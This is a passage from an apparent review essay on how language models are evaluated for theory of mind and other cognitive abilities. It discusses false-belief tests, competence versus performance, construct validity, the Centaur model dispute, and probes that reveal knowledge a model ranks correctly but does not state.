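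Dennett's view requires more of a model than one correct answer. Suppose someone credits a model with keeping track of Sally's belief because it answers "table". That attribution also predicts that the model will expect Sally to be surprised when she finds the table empty, and will expect her to say "on the table" if Anne asks where the sandwich is. If the model fails on these questions, or on an altered story in which Sally can see the move through a window, the attribution no longer predicts well, and on Dennett's view the model hardly counts as tracking Sally's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model's beliefs be coherent rules out some of the same cases.

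Block's machine is a problem for Dennett's view, because treating it as an intelligent speaker would predict its behaviour perfectly for as long as its table lasted. A defender can reply that no real system could produce such behaviour from a table, so in practice broad predictive success is a sign of suitable machinery. That may well be true, but behaviour is then only evidence of what is inside, and we can ask how strong that evidence is in a particular case.

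### The same answers from different computations

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between a behaviour match and a computation match with the mirror test for self-recognition. A researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and places them in front of a mirror. If they touch their own forehead, the researcher concludes that they recognise themselves. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot would pass by matching the behaviour without matching the computation behind it. Its success would not show that it recognises itself, or that the test is invalid for people.

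Neither has to be true, because the test can be informative about children, who have no such rule built in, and uninformative about a robot that does. Hu and colleagues describe the same choice in the debate about language models. After GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, Michal Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the classic tasks do not measure it in people. The robot example shows a third possibility, which is that the tasks may measure theory of mind in people but not in language models.

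According to Hu and colleagues, most studies that find theory of mind in language models show that a model gives the same answers as people, while most that find it lacking use altered stories to argue that the model doesn't reach its answers the way people do. Both conclusions can be right about the same model. The remaining disagreement is over whether "has theory of mind" should mean giving the same answers as people or reaching them in the same way, and more test scores will not settle that.

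Behaviour can still rule out particular processes. A blue dot, or a red dot on the wall, would expose the robot at once. Hu and colleagues recommend designing tests around a proposed computation, changing the surface details while keeping the principle the same. In one benchmark, a system sees agents save effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It then has to predict what an agent will do when the shortest way is through a hole in a barrier. A rule about bridges can't explain success on this test, but any other process that makes the same predictions could.

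Repeated testing can also make a model look better than it is. Hu and colleagues imagine a multiplication program that only looks up answers in a table. Whenever someone finds a problem it gets wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the table. Its score rises, but it never learns to multiply. A company that keeps updating a model on the examples it got wrong could produce the same effect, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that are not updated.

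### Competence and performance

The robot succeeds without the ability that the test is meant to measure. A system can also have the ability and still fail. Psychologists allow for both cases by distinguishing competence from performance, and Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should do the same. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the two terms without mentioning knowledge, so that applying them to machines doesn't assume that machines have knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

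A model can answer a false-belief question correctly without tracking what the character believes. In a story from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually there.

Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2024 grammar study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank as an example of models failing a test because of its format. In one version, the researchers showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked it to reply with the number of the better sentence. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the replies did. Answering the question requires a model to judge the sentences and report its judgement as a number, which is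 a separate skill from grammar.

Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. A 2022 study found that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

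A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. The researchers gave it a sentence to complete about someone who makes small lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who needs larger jars "because the ____ were too big". With the same parameters and the same question, the model preferred the wrong answer, "jars", after a few passes and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more passes.

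Sometimes a model contains both a lookup table and a general method. In small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), researchers found a circuit that computed the answer for any pair of numbers. The networks still got new problems wrong for a while because previously memorised answers interfered, and their scores rose once training had removed those answers. A tester who saw only the early errors would have concluded that the networks had not learned to add.

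A researcher could excuse any failure by saying that the model has the competence but something got in the way. To guard against this, the researcher has to name the obstacle, remove it without giving away the answer, and check that the score improves, as the grammar study did. Millière and Rathkopf add that the most direct check is to look inside the model.

Researchers commit "auxiliary oversight" when they take every failure as proof that a model lacks an ability. A related habit, "anthropofabulation", is holding machines to a standard that people would not meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of demanding near-perfect grammar scores from a network while dismissing people's grammatical mistakes as slips. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring how people actually do on a test, because people too make more errors on some of the altered false-belief stories.

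Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's method because it differs from the human one. They argue that a model that has learned a general way of adding is competent at addition even if no person adds like that, whereas a model that relies on a giant table of sums is not, because it cannot do sums that are missing from the table. This puts them at odds with Hu and colleagues, who want theory of mind tests to detect the computations that people use. I think the two standards suit different claims. A general method should be enough to show that a model can work out what others believe, but the model has to use the human method if it is to show how people do it.

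### Construct validity

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well language-model benchmarks address this. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

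A sound test for people can be a poor test for models. For example, some school mathematics competitions forbid calculators, so the people who set them choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on such questions does not predict how it will do with awkward numbers.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of what validity requires. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, the ability must exist in the test-taker, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks researchers cannot yet show this for something as broad as reasoning in a language model. On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether the conclusions people draw from a score are justified, but this offers little explanation of what reasoning is. Freiesleben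 prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, on which an ability gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a map of how it relates to other abilities and to particular tasks.

For reasoning, his procedure goes like this:

1. Draw up the network, starting from an established theory of human abilities. It might state that reasoning goes with good working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence.
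2. Build tests of narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and check that independent tests of the same task agree.
3. Combine these into a reasoning score and see whether, across many models, it correlates with the other scores as the network predicts.
4. If it does not, revise either the tests or the network.

This would catch some bad benchmarks. For example, if models with very low working-memory scores had high reasoning scores, something would be wrong with the tests or the theory. But it cannot establish a computation match. A collection of Block's machines, each copied from a different person, would show all the correlations the theory predicts. Larger models also tend to do better at most things, so many tests will correlate regardless of what they measure. Freiesleben accepts that a good fit with the network does not meet Borsboom's causal standard, but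 values it as a partial justification for using words like "reasoning" about models.

Van Duijn and colleagues ask for behaviour that persists when the test is changed, backed by evidence at both the representational and the mechanistic level. Few claims about language models have all of this support.

### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025 as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. They trained Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a transcript of what they have seen, chosen and been told so far. Its predictions are more accurate than those of models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, including for people whose data was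 not used to train it.

The two-step task, one of the experiments, has been central to the dispute. A participant picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the participant picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. The chance that each alien does so changes slowly. If a rocket goes to its unusual planet and the participant finds treasure there, a simple learner picks the same rocket again because it led to a reward. A planner picks the other rocket, because that one usually goes to the planet with the treasure. People do some of both, in varying proportions, and Centaur reproduces this variation. It also predicts choices well when the task's story has magic carpets instead of rockets.

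Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, deny that any of this shows human-like cognition. They call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level behaviour the "ascription fallacy". Centaur was trained to match people's choices, and many different mechanisms could produce the same choices, so a close match doesn't show how it works inside. Binz and colleagues had also reported that Centaur's activations predicted participants' brain activity better than the original Llama's did, but such a correlation can arise because the model and the people were doing the same task.

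To back this up, Da Pelo and colleagues tested five language models that had not been trained on Psych-101, giving each a file that described the reward structure of the two-step task. They measured fit by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the choice a person made, so lower values mean a better fit. For example, a value of 0.51 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.51, or about 0.60.

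| Source of the predictions | Average −ln p | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing between two options | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1, without the extra training | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the file | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Centaur | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The result is weaker than it looks, because the models may have had an advantage that the participants lacked. The file included the reward for the current trial, which a participant learns only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, Llama 4 Maverick's figure rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, which is close to pure guessing. The probabilities for these models are also estimates from repeated sampling, whereas Centaur's come directly from its output.

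Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur for cognitive plausibility. It got 0.96 for matching human performance, 0.37 for the range of abilities it covers and 0.17 for having the mechanisms that theories of human learning describe. With mechanisms weighted at half and the other two at a quarter each, the total is 0.42 out of 1. This score depends heavily on the choice of criteria. Sensory and motor abilities, which no text-only model can have, make up half of the score for range. Centaur also gets zero for learning from feedback, because its parameters stay fixed during the task, and zero for planning, because it has no explicit step that combines the odds of reaching each planet with the value of going there. Da Pelo and colleagues based these zeros on how Centaur was built and trained. They did not search its activations for either process, and a model can develop something nobody built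 into it, as researchers found with the board representation in Othello-GPT.

The ascription fallacy is nonetheless real, so a defence of Centaur needs more than its fit. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out that Centaur fits many different experiments. A chance regularity in the materials might explain a good fit to one experiment, but is much less likely to explain a good fit to many different ones. They still hold that fit alone is insufficient, and that researchers should compare models that differ in known ways to find out which features the fit depends on.

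The best reply so far comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. Critics had suggested that Centaur mostly continues patterns in a person's earlier choices and pays little attention to the task. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the transcripts to see what the predictions depended on. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing was left:

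R = (ln k − L_reduced) / (ln k − L_full),

where k is the number of options, and L_full and L_reduced are the average −ln p with the full and the reduced transcript. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. Across eight of the models and 27 experiments, R was 0.84 without the instructions. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only the earlier choices left, it was −0.26.

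So these models do use the content of the experiments. The negative values mean that the models did worse than guessing, which may be partly because they had not been trained on transcripts like these. A model trained from the start on choices alone might score higher than −0.26.

A second test avoids this problem by keeping the content of earlier trials and shuffling only their order. In one experiment, participants picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects. The order carried no information, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions.

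This answers the criticism that the models ignore the task, at least for smaller relatives of Centaur. It does not show that they process the task as people do, and Oh and Gobet don't claim that it does. Some of their other results suggest that a close fit provides little evidence about mechanism. With suitable training, a model of 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on Psych-101. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, only three of the 14 trained models beat the best model without that training.

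Oh and Gobet propose a more modest use for models of this kind, which is to estimate how predictable people's choices in an experiment are. If a psychological theory predicts those choices much less well than the model, the theory has missed some pattern in the behaviour. The model does not explain the pattern, but psychologists can use it to decide where to look. Oh and Gobet leave it to studies of the model's activations to determine whether the extra training also makes its internal processing more like a person's.

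## Theory-of-mind tests given in words

Since 2023, researchers have designed a series of tests to find out whether models pass false-belief tests only because of memorised text, particular words or the format of the question. Some of the new tests have introduced new problems.

### Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate"

Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had emerged in language models, based on tests with two kinds of story. In one, as with Sally's sandwich, someone moves an object while another person is away. In the other, a container has a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", which she has never seen before, and reads the label. The model has to say what is in the bag and what Sam believes is in it. Hu and colleagues report that Kosinski tested 11 models and compared them with children from earlier studies. GPT-4 scored 75%,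 level with six-year-olds. GPT-4 is an old model now, but much of the later work was a response to this result.

A model could pass these tests by recognising the type of story and giving its usual ending. In 2023 Tomer Ullman tested this by making small changes to the stories that alter the correct answer. In one version, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label should not mislead her. Models that had solved the original, including GPT-3.5, still predicted that she would believe the bag held chocolate, as expected if they had learned how such stories usually end.

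However, the altered story also requires the model to know that someone looking at a transparent bag can see what is inside, and failing to know this is different from failing to understand beliefs. Hu and colleagues add that readers expect every sentence in a story to matter. If the story also mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may conclude that she can only use the label to tell what is inside. Nobody would conclude that from watching the scene. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on altered stories, though still better than the models.

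Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. It did badly on faux pas stories, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact, such as insulting a friend's curtains without realising that they are new. A follow-up traced these failures to caution. GPT-4 would not say whether the speaker had known, since the story did not state it outright, but it answered well when asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not. The original questions had therefore understated its ability. They had overstated that of Llama 2, which beat people on them apparently because it tended to say that speakers did not know, whatever the story.

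Rewriting the stories also helps guard against memorisation. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) used each standard story in its original form, with new names and objects, and with an entirely new scenario. They gave the stories to 11 models and to 37 children aged seven and eight. They asked "Why?" after the answers and awarded two of the three points for the explanation, so a lucky guess earned little. Most of the models beat the children on first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world.

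Second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about someone else's beliefs, were harder. In the standard story, an ice-cream man tells Sally that he is moving his truck from the fountain to the swings. He later tells Anne too, but Sally doesn't know this. The model has to say where Sally thinks Anne has gone to buy ice cream, and the correct answer is the fountain. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed above the children's level on these stories. GPT-3 did poorly throughout. Kosinski had reported better results for it, probably because Kosinski let it complete a sentence, whereas van Duijn and colleagues asked it open questions.

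### Stories chosen because models fail them

A model can still recognise a plot when it is reused in a new scenario. ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues published in 2025, makes this much harder. A program builds each story one action at a time and records the facts and what each character believes. Beth might salt an apple, leave the kitchen and text Charles to tell him. The program can then use its record to answer "Does Anne know that the apple is salted?" A search procedure selects the stories that models are most likely to get wrong. On some sets of these stories, GPT-4o scored as low as 9% and Llama-3.1-70B as low as 0%.

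These stories are new and follow no standard plot, so memorised endings are little help. But because the search selects for stories that models get wrong, the scores don't measure how often a model fails on ordinary stories. A search for stories that confuse people would probably find some too. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, adapted ExploreToM without the search and found much higher scores. They also tested newer models, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the models being better.

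### Reading probabilities instead of answers

The faux pas results show how much the phrasing of a question can matter. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, which introduced the 192 false-belief passages, avoided this problem by asking no question. It stopped each passage before its last word and compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two locations.

They also had 1,156 people read one passage each and fill in the last word. They excluded almost half of them, mostly for wrong answers to check questions about where the object had really been at the start and at the end. The remaining 613 people were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for GPT-3. This lead depends on the exclusions. If the researchers had kept everyone who named one of the two locations, people would have scored 73.1%, slightly below the model. However, many of the excluded people were probably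 not paying attention, since three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location.

The researchers mainly wanted to find out how much of people's behaviour could be explained by exposure to language. They first predicted each person's answer from GPT-3's log-odds for the same passage and details such as the order in which the passage mentioned the locations. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved these predictions considerably, so people were responding to the character's knowledge in a way that GPT-3 did not fully reproduce.

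Because GPT-3 was a single commercial model that its maker has since withdrawn, Trott and colleagues repeated the analysis on 41 open models from five families. In 14 of them (34%), the log-odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, and always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The most accurate models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. No model accounted for the whole human effect. The best one explained 26% of the variation between passages in how people answered.

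One of the best performers was a base model, which had only learned to predict text. A system can therefore learn from text alone, without any social life, to be sensitive to what a character has seen. It is less certain that people must rely on something besides language, because the sample left out the strongest commercial models and scores were still rising with model size. These models also read far more text than a person meets in a lifetime, so even a model that matched people perfectly would not show that children learn about beliefs in this way.

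The researchers wrote the passages themselves, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them. They also balanced the order of the locations, so the model could not do well by following a simple rule about position. But they could not remove every word that might influence the answer.

### What the word "thinks" does

People often use "thinks" when a belief may be false. A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", not "Alex thinks" so. A model could therefore learn from text alone to associate "thinks" with mistakes. Trott and colleagues found that most models favoured the object's old location more after "thinks" than after an action such as "looks for" or "goes to get". People did too, and the size of their effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range, so what people have read could be enough to explain how they respond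 to "thinks". But people responded more strongly than any model to what the character had seen.

The word "thinks" biases models' answers, which makes false-belief scores hard to interpret. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on the same passages. "Thinks" raised accuracy when the character had not seen the move and lowered it when the character had. The figures for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining show how large the effect can be. The columns give model size in billions of parameters, and guessing would score 50%.

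| Passage | 1 | 7 | 13 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Missed the move, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Watched the move, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Watched the move, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

Scores in the second row rise with model size until they are nearly perfect, but the fourth row rules out nearly perfect theory of mind as the explanation. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model usually chose the old location even when the character had watched the object leave it. It averaged 56% over the two "thinks" rows, and always naming the old location would have scored 50%. The largest model is more impressive, scoring 83% and 75% with the neutral wording. Neither a fixed preference for one location nor the word "thinks" can explain those scores.

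Across the 17 models, larger models did better on the false-belief passages but worse on the true-belief ones. Adults also find the true-belief passages slightly harder, but the difference is much smaller. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo 2 and did not find the passages in it, so memorised answers do not explain the pattern. They attribute it to models having learned both the typical plot of false-belief stories and the typical use of "thinks". In one model, they shifted many of the answers by adding or subtracting an internal direction associated with "thinks".

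Instruction tuning made the models a little less dependent on the word "thinks", while training for reasoning made them more dependent on it. But the researchers measured the probabilities directly after the passage, before the reasoning models could work through the story in writing. The result shows how the extra training changed the models' immediate predictions, but not how well they do when they reason.

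### How the ability develops during training

The developers of OLMo 2 have released copies of the model from many points in its training, so researchers can see what it learns first. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that it scored over 80% on a grammar test after reading 0.05% of its training text, but did not do better than chance on the false-belief passages until it had read 12.5%. Its grammar scores then stayed stable, while its false-belief scores went up and down.

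Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, a family of models trained on roughly a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size and the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed at chance. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in pretraining. Models therefore seem to need both size and a lot of training text. These two models did better than chance on false beliefs only when the sentence contained "thinks". Later training on instructions and preferred answers helped the 13-billion-parameter model most on false-belief passages without that word.

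A reader presumably has to know where an object is and who moved it to follow a character's belief about its location. Rivière and colleagues tested this with 768 further passages. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The added sentences tested whether the model knew the wine's first and last locations, who had put it in the garage, and who had moved it to the fridge. The 13-billion-parameter model mostly learned the two locations and who moved the object before it improved on false beliefs, and it did better on these facts than on false beliefs. One would expect this order if the model used the facts to work out what characters believe.

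However, the model could not reliably identify who had put the wine in the garage, and tended to name Marta, who had moved it later. It also favoured the garage after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", although she had just taken the wine out of there. This preference was stronger when David had not seen the move, which doesn't affect what Marta believes. So the model could complete the sentence about David correctly without tracking the two characters' beliefs separately. Asking about the second character is a simple way to reveal this error, which a false-belief test with questions only about the first would miss.

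### Reasoning models and altered stories

Ullman's altered stories are public, so later models may have trained on them. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote 14 new stories on the same principles, two for each of seven kinds of alteration. A correct answer with correct reasoning scored 1. An answer scored 0.5 if it was nearly correct, or if the model corrected it when asked for its reasons.

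| Model | Score out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude, with written reasoning | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 |
| Claude, without written reasoning | 7 |

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it took into account that Jake had packed the box and written the label. Claude could evidently solve the problem, but not reliably on the first attempt. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent at finding answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

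With reasoning, Claude got full marks on all but two kinds of story, on which it scored zero. GPT-5 got half marks on one of these kinds, and no other model got any. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false belief task in its reasoning and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is lying in the open, so Adu would see it on walking in.

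De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the difference is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. A simpler explanation is that Claude responded to the familiar type of story and missed the difference, as GPT-3.5 had done with the transparent bag. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The researchers also did not give these stories to people, some of whom might say that Adu would go to the chest first.

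These results are consistent with those of Kouwenhoven and colleagues, even though reasoning helps in one study and reasoning training does harm in the other. Claude was the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, so the improvement probably came from being able to write out the steps. The open models had reasoning training but no chance to write out the steps.

Models now handle higher-order beliefs surprisingly well. In 2023, researchers found that accuracy fell as beliefs became more nested. Hu and colleagues cite a later study by Winnie Street and colleagues in which GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order inferences. De Haan and colleagues used true-or-false statements such as "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew the location of the store", which is third-order. With reasoning, Claude judged all the second- to fifth-order statements correctly. Without reasoning,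 it got only half of the third-order statements right, but all of the fourth- and fifth-order ones.

If depth were the main difficulty, the fifth-order statements would have been the hardest, but they were not. There were few statements at each level, and different models tended to fail on the same ones, so the wording of particular statements may have mattered more. The test also includes questions about the facts of the story, to check whether a model has lost track of it. Models made about half as many errors on these questions.

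### Saying what someone believes and acting on it

In all the tests described so far, the model answers a question or predicts the next word. People also use their understanding of what others believe to decide what to do, for instance whether to tell a friend that a meeting has moved. By 2023 researchers had reported that GPT-4 could keep track of what characters believed but had trouble choosing actions based on those beliefs.

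*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game in which the model and a teammate, B, play against C and D. The players watch objects go into containers, and some players leave the room and miss a change. The game then announces which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model may tell a player what is in the container, ask a player about it, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and passing has no penalty.

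If B will have to answer and missed a swap, the model should tell B what is there now. If B's belief is already correct, telling B wastes half a point. The right move depends on what B believes, but the model is never asked about that belief. The story contains no verb like "thinks", and a memorised answer to the Sally story would not help. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people. The people did well on every part of the game.

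When the models had to choose without first writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer ones reached human level when the choice depended on another player's beliefs. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect. The most common mistake without written reasoning was revealing too much, even to an opponent.

Two control experiments help locate the problem. In the first, Ackerman kept the stories but asked six models directly about the players, and the models identified B's false belief 99.7% of the time. In the second, he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and left the rules unchanged. Accuracy at deciding whether B's belief was true or false, and so whether to speak, rose from 64.3% to 97.4%. So the models could work out a belief when asked about it and act on a belief they were given, but they often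 failed when they had to do both in a single step. This also explains why writing out the situation first helped so much.

In the controls, the models passed readily enough once they had the list, so it is unlikely that they had misunderstood the rules or were just too eager to share information. Ackerman also lengthened the stories. Adding events that changed nobody's beliefs had no consistent effect on accuracy, but adding changes of belief lowered it, as one would expect if the models were tracking beliefs and made more mistakes when there were more changes to follow.

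The models had much more trouble with their own ignorance. In some stories the model's character leaves the room while others stay behind. The contents may have changed in the meantime, so the character should ask B. Without reasoning, no model did much better than chance, and newer models did no better than older ones. Even on the direct questions, only 61.5% of answers were correct. The newest models tested were from Anthropic's 4.6, OpenAI's 5.4 and Google's 3.1 series, so the finding may not hold for later ones. Some reasoning models solved these stories, and they did so more often when they wrote about their character as "I" than as "you".

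In Slater and colleagues' version of the false-belief task, the model had to give Sally a false belief, for example by sending her out of the room and then moving the object, rather than read how she came to have one. Each of the 600 tasks also had a version with questions, in which the model read a story that reached the same goal and had to answer every question about it correctly. The table gives the results of the four strongest models on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

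| Model | All questions correct | Goal reached by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 (84%) | 148 (34%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 356 (81%) | 160 (36%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 355 (81%) | 209 (48%) |
| GPT-5 | 338 (77%) | 350 (80%) |

For three of the models, acting was much harder than answering. Planning may explain part of the difference, because a model that acts has to make several statements true at the same time, whereas it can answer questions one by one. But planning probably doesn't explain all of it, since goals that involved only true beliefs were much easier to reach. A goal that involves a false belief also requires the model to control what a character sees.

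GPT-5 had no such gap. It even reached 74 goals for which it had failed the matching questions, so testing it only with questions would have underestimated it on those tasks. Slater and colleagues suggest that its training as an agent may have prepared it better for tasks than for questions, but they could not confirm this. GPT-5 also did better than the 40 people in the study, who had all passed two simple tasks first, although its scores varied more between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. The characters in these tasks always went where the model sent them, which real people might not do.

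Some tests go further by using an opponent who reacts to the player. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 2,099 runs of various models and 251 people play one of two games against a computer. In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does well by predicting the employer, who is also trying to predict the employee. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while most of the older models earned less. DeepSeek's chat model chose to work in only 1.4% of the rounds, so it hardly responded to its opponent.

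The three older models earned more when the researchers had them predict the employer's choice first and then used the best reply to that prediction. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, so accurate prediction does not explain the other two models' gains. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so becoming less predictable may have been enough to raise earnings.

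The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the letters J, Q and Z in place of the usual words so that language models could not rely on habits learned from text. The computer played at three levels of sophistication. As it became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better, and GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level. GPT-5 had an advantage, because people had three seconds for each choice while it could reason before answering. Sohail and colleagues then compared several mathematical models of how a player might reason about an opponent. One model best fitted people's choices and another best fitted GPT-5's, although the first fitted GPT-5's choices about as well as the second before the researchers penalised it for complexity.

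## Measuring what a model knows

In theory-of-mind tests, researchers got different results from the same model depending on whether they read its answers, its word probabilities or its choices in a game. Measures of factual knowledge often disagree too. To find out whether a model knows who wrote a certain book, a researcher can ask it, compare the probabilities it gives to various authors, or train a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. Anyone who claims that a model knows a fact therefore has to say which measure they used.

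### Who makes the Volvo B58?

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put this question to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. This B58 is a bus, and the right answer is "Volvo Buses", though the researchers also accepted "Volvo". The wording seems to give away the answer, although "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. They had the model answer 1,000 times, added "Volvo Buses", which it had never given, and scored the six different answers in several ways.

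| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when checking it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The model usually answers "BMW", and its probabilities favour "BMW" over "Volvo" by more than 60 to 1. When the researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether that answer was correct, "Volvo Buses" did much better, but only tied with "BMW Group". The linear probe, which they had trained on other questions, ranked both correct answers highest.

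To compare such rankings, Gekhman and colleagues pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and K is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" higher than none, so K is 3/8. Scoring by checking gives 5/8, because a tie doesn't count as a win for the right answer, and scoring with the probe gives 8/8.

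K can be perfect even when the probe's scores are low. Each score estimates the probability that an answer is right, and even "Volvo Buses" scored below 0.5. Someone who used the probe to judge answers one at a time, accepting only those that scored above 0.5, would have rejected all six.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not write

Gekhman and colleagues gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, including the bus question. In all 12 combinations of model and subject, the probe had a higher average K than any measure based on the model's output probabilities. Its lead averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts. The researchers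 call such cases an extreme form of "hidden knowledge" and compare them to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

The hidden knowledge was of some practical use. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7%. Even with the right answer added wherever it was missing, the probe chose correctly only 32.0% of the time.

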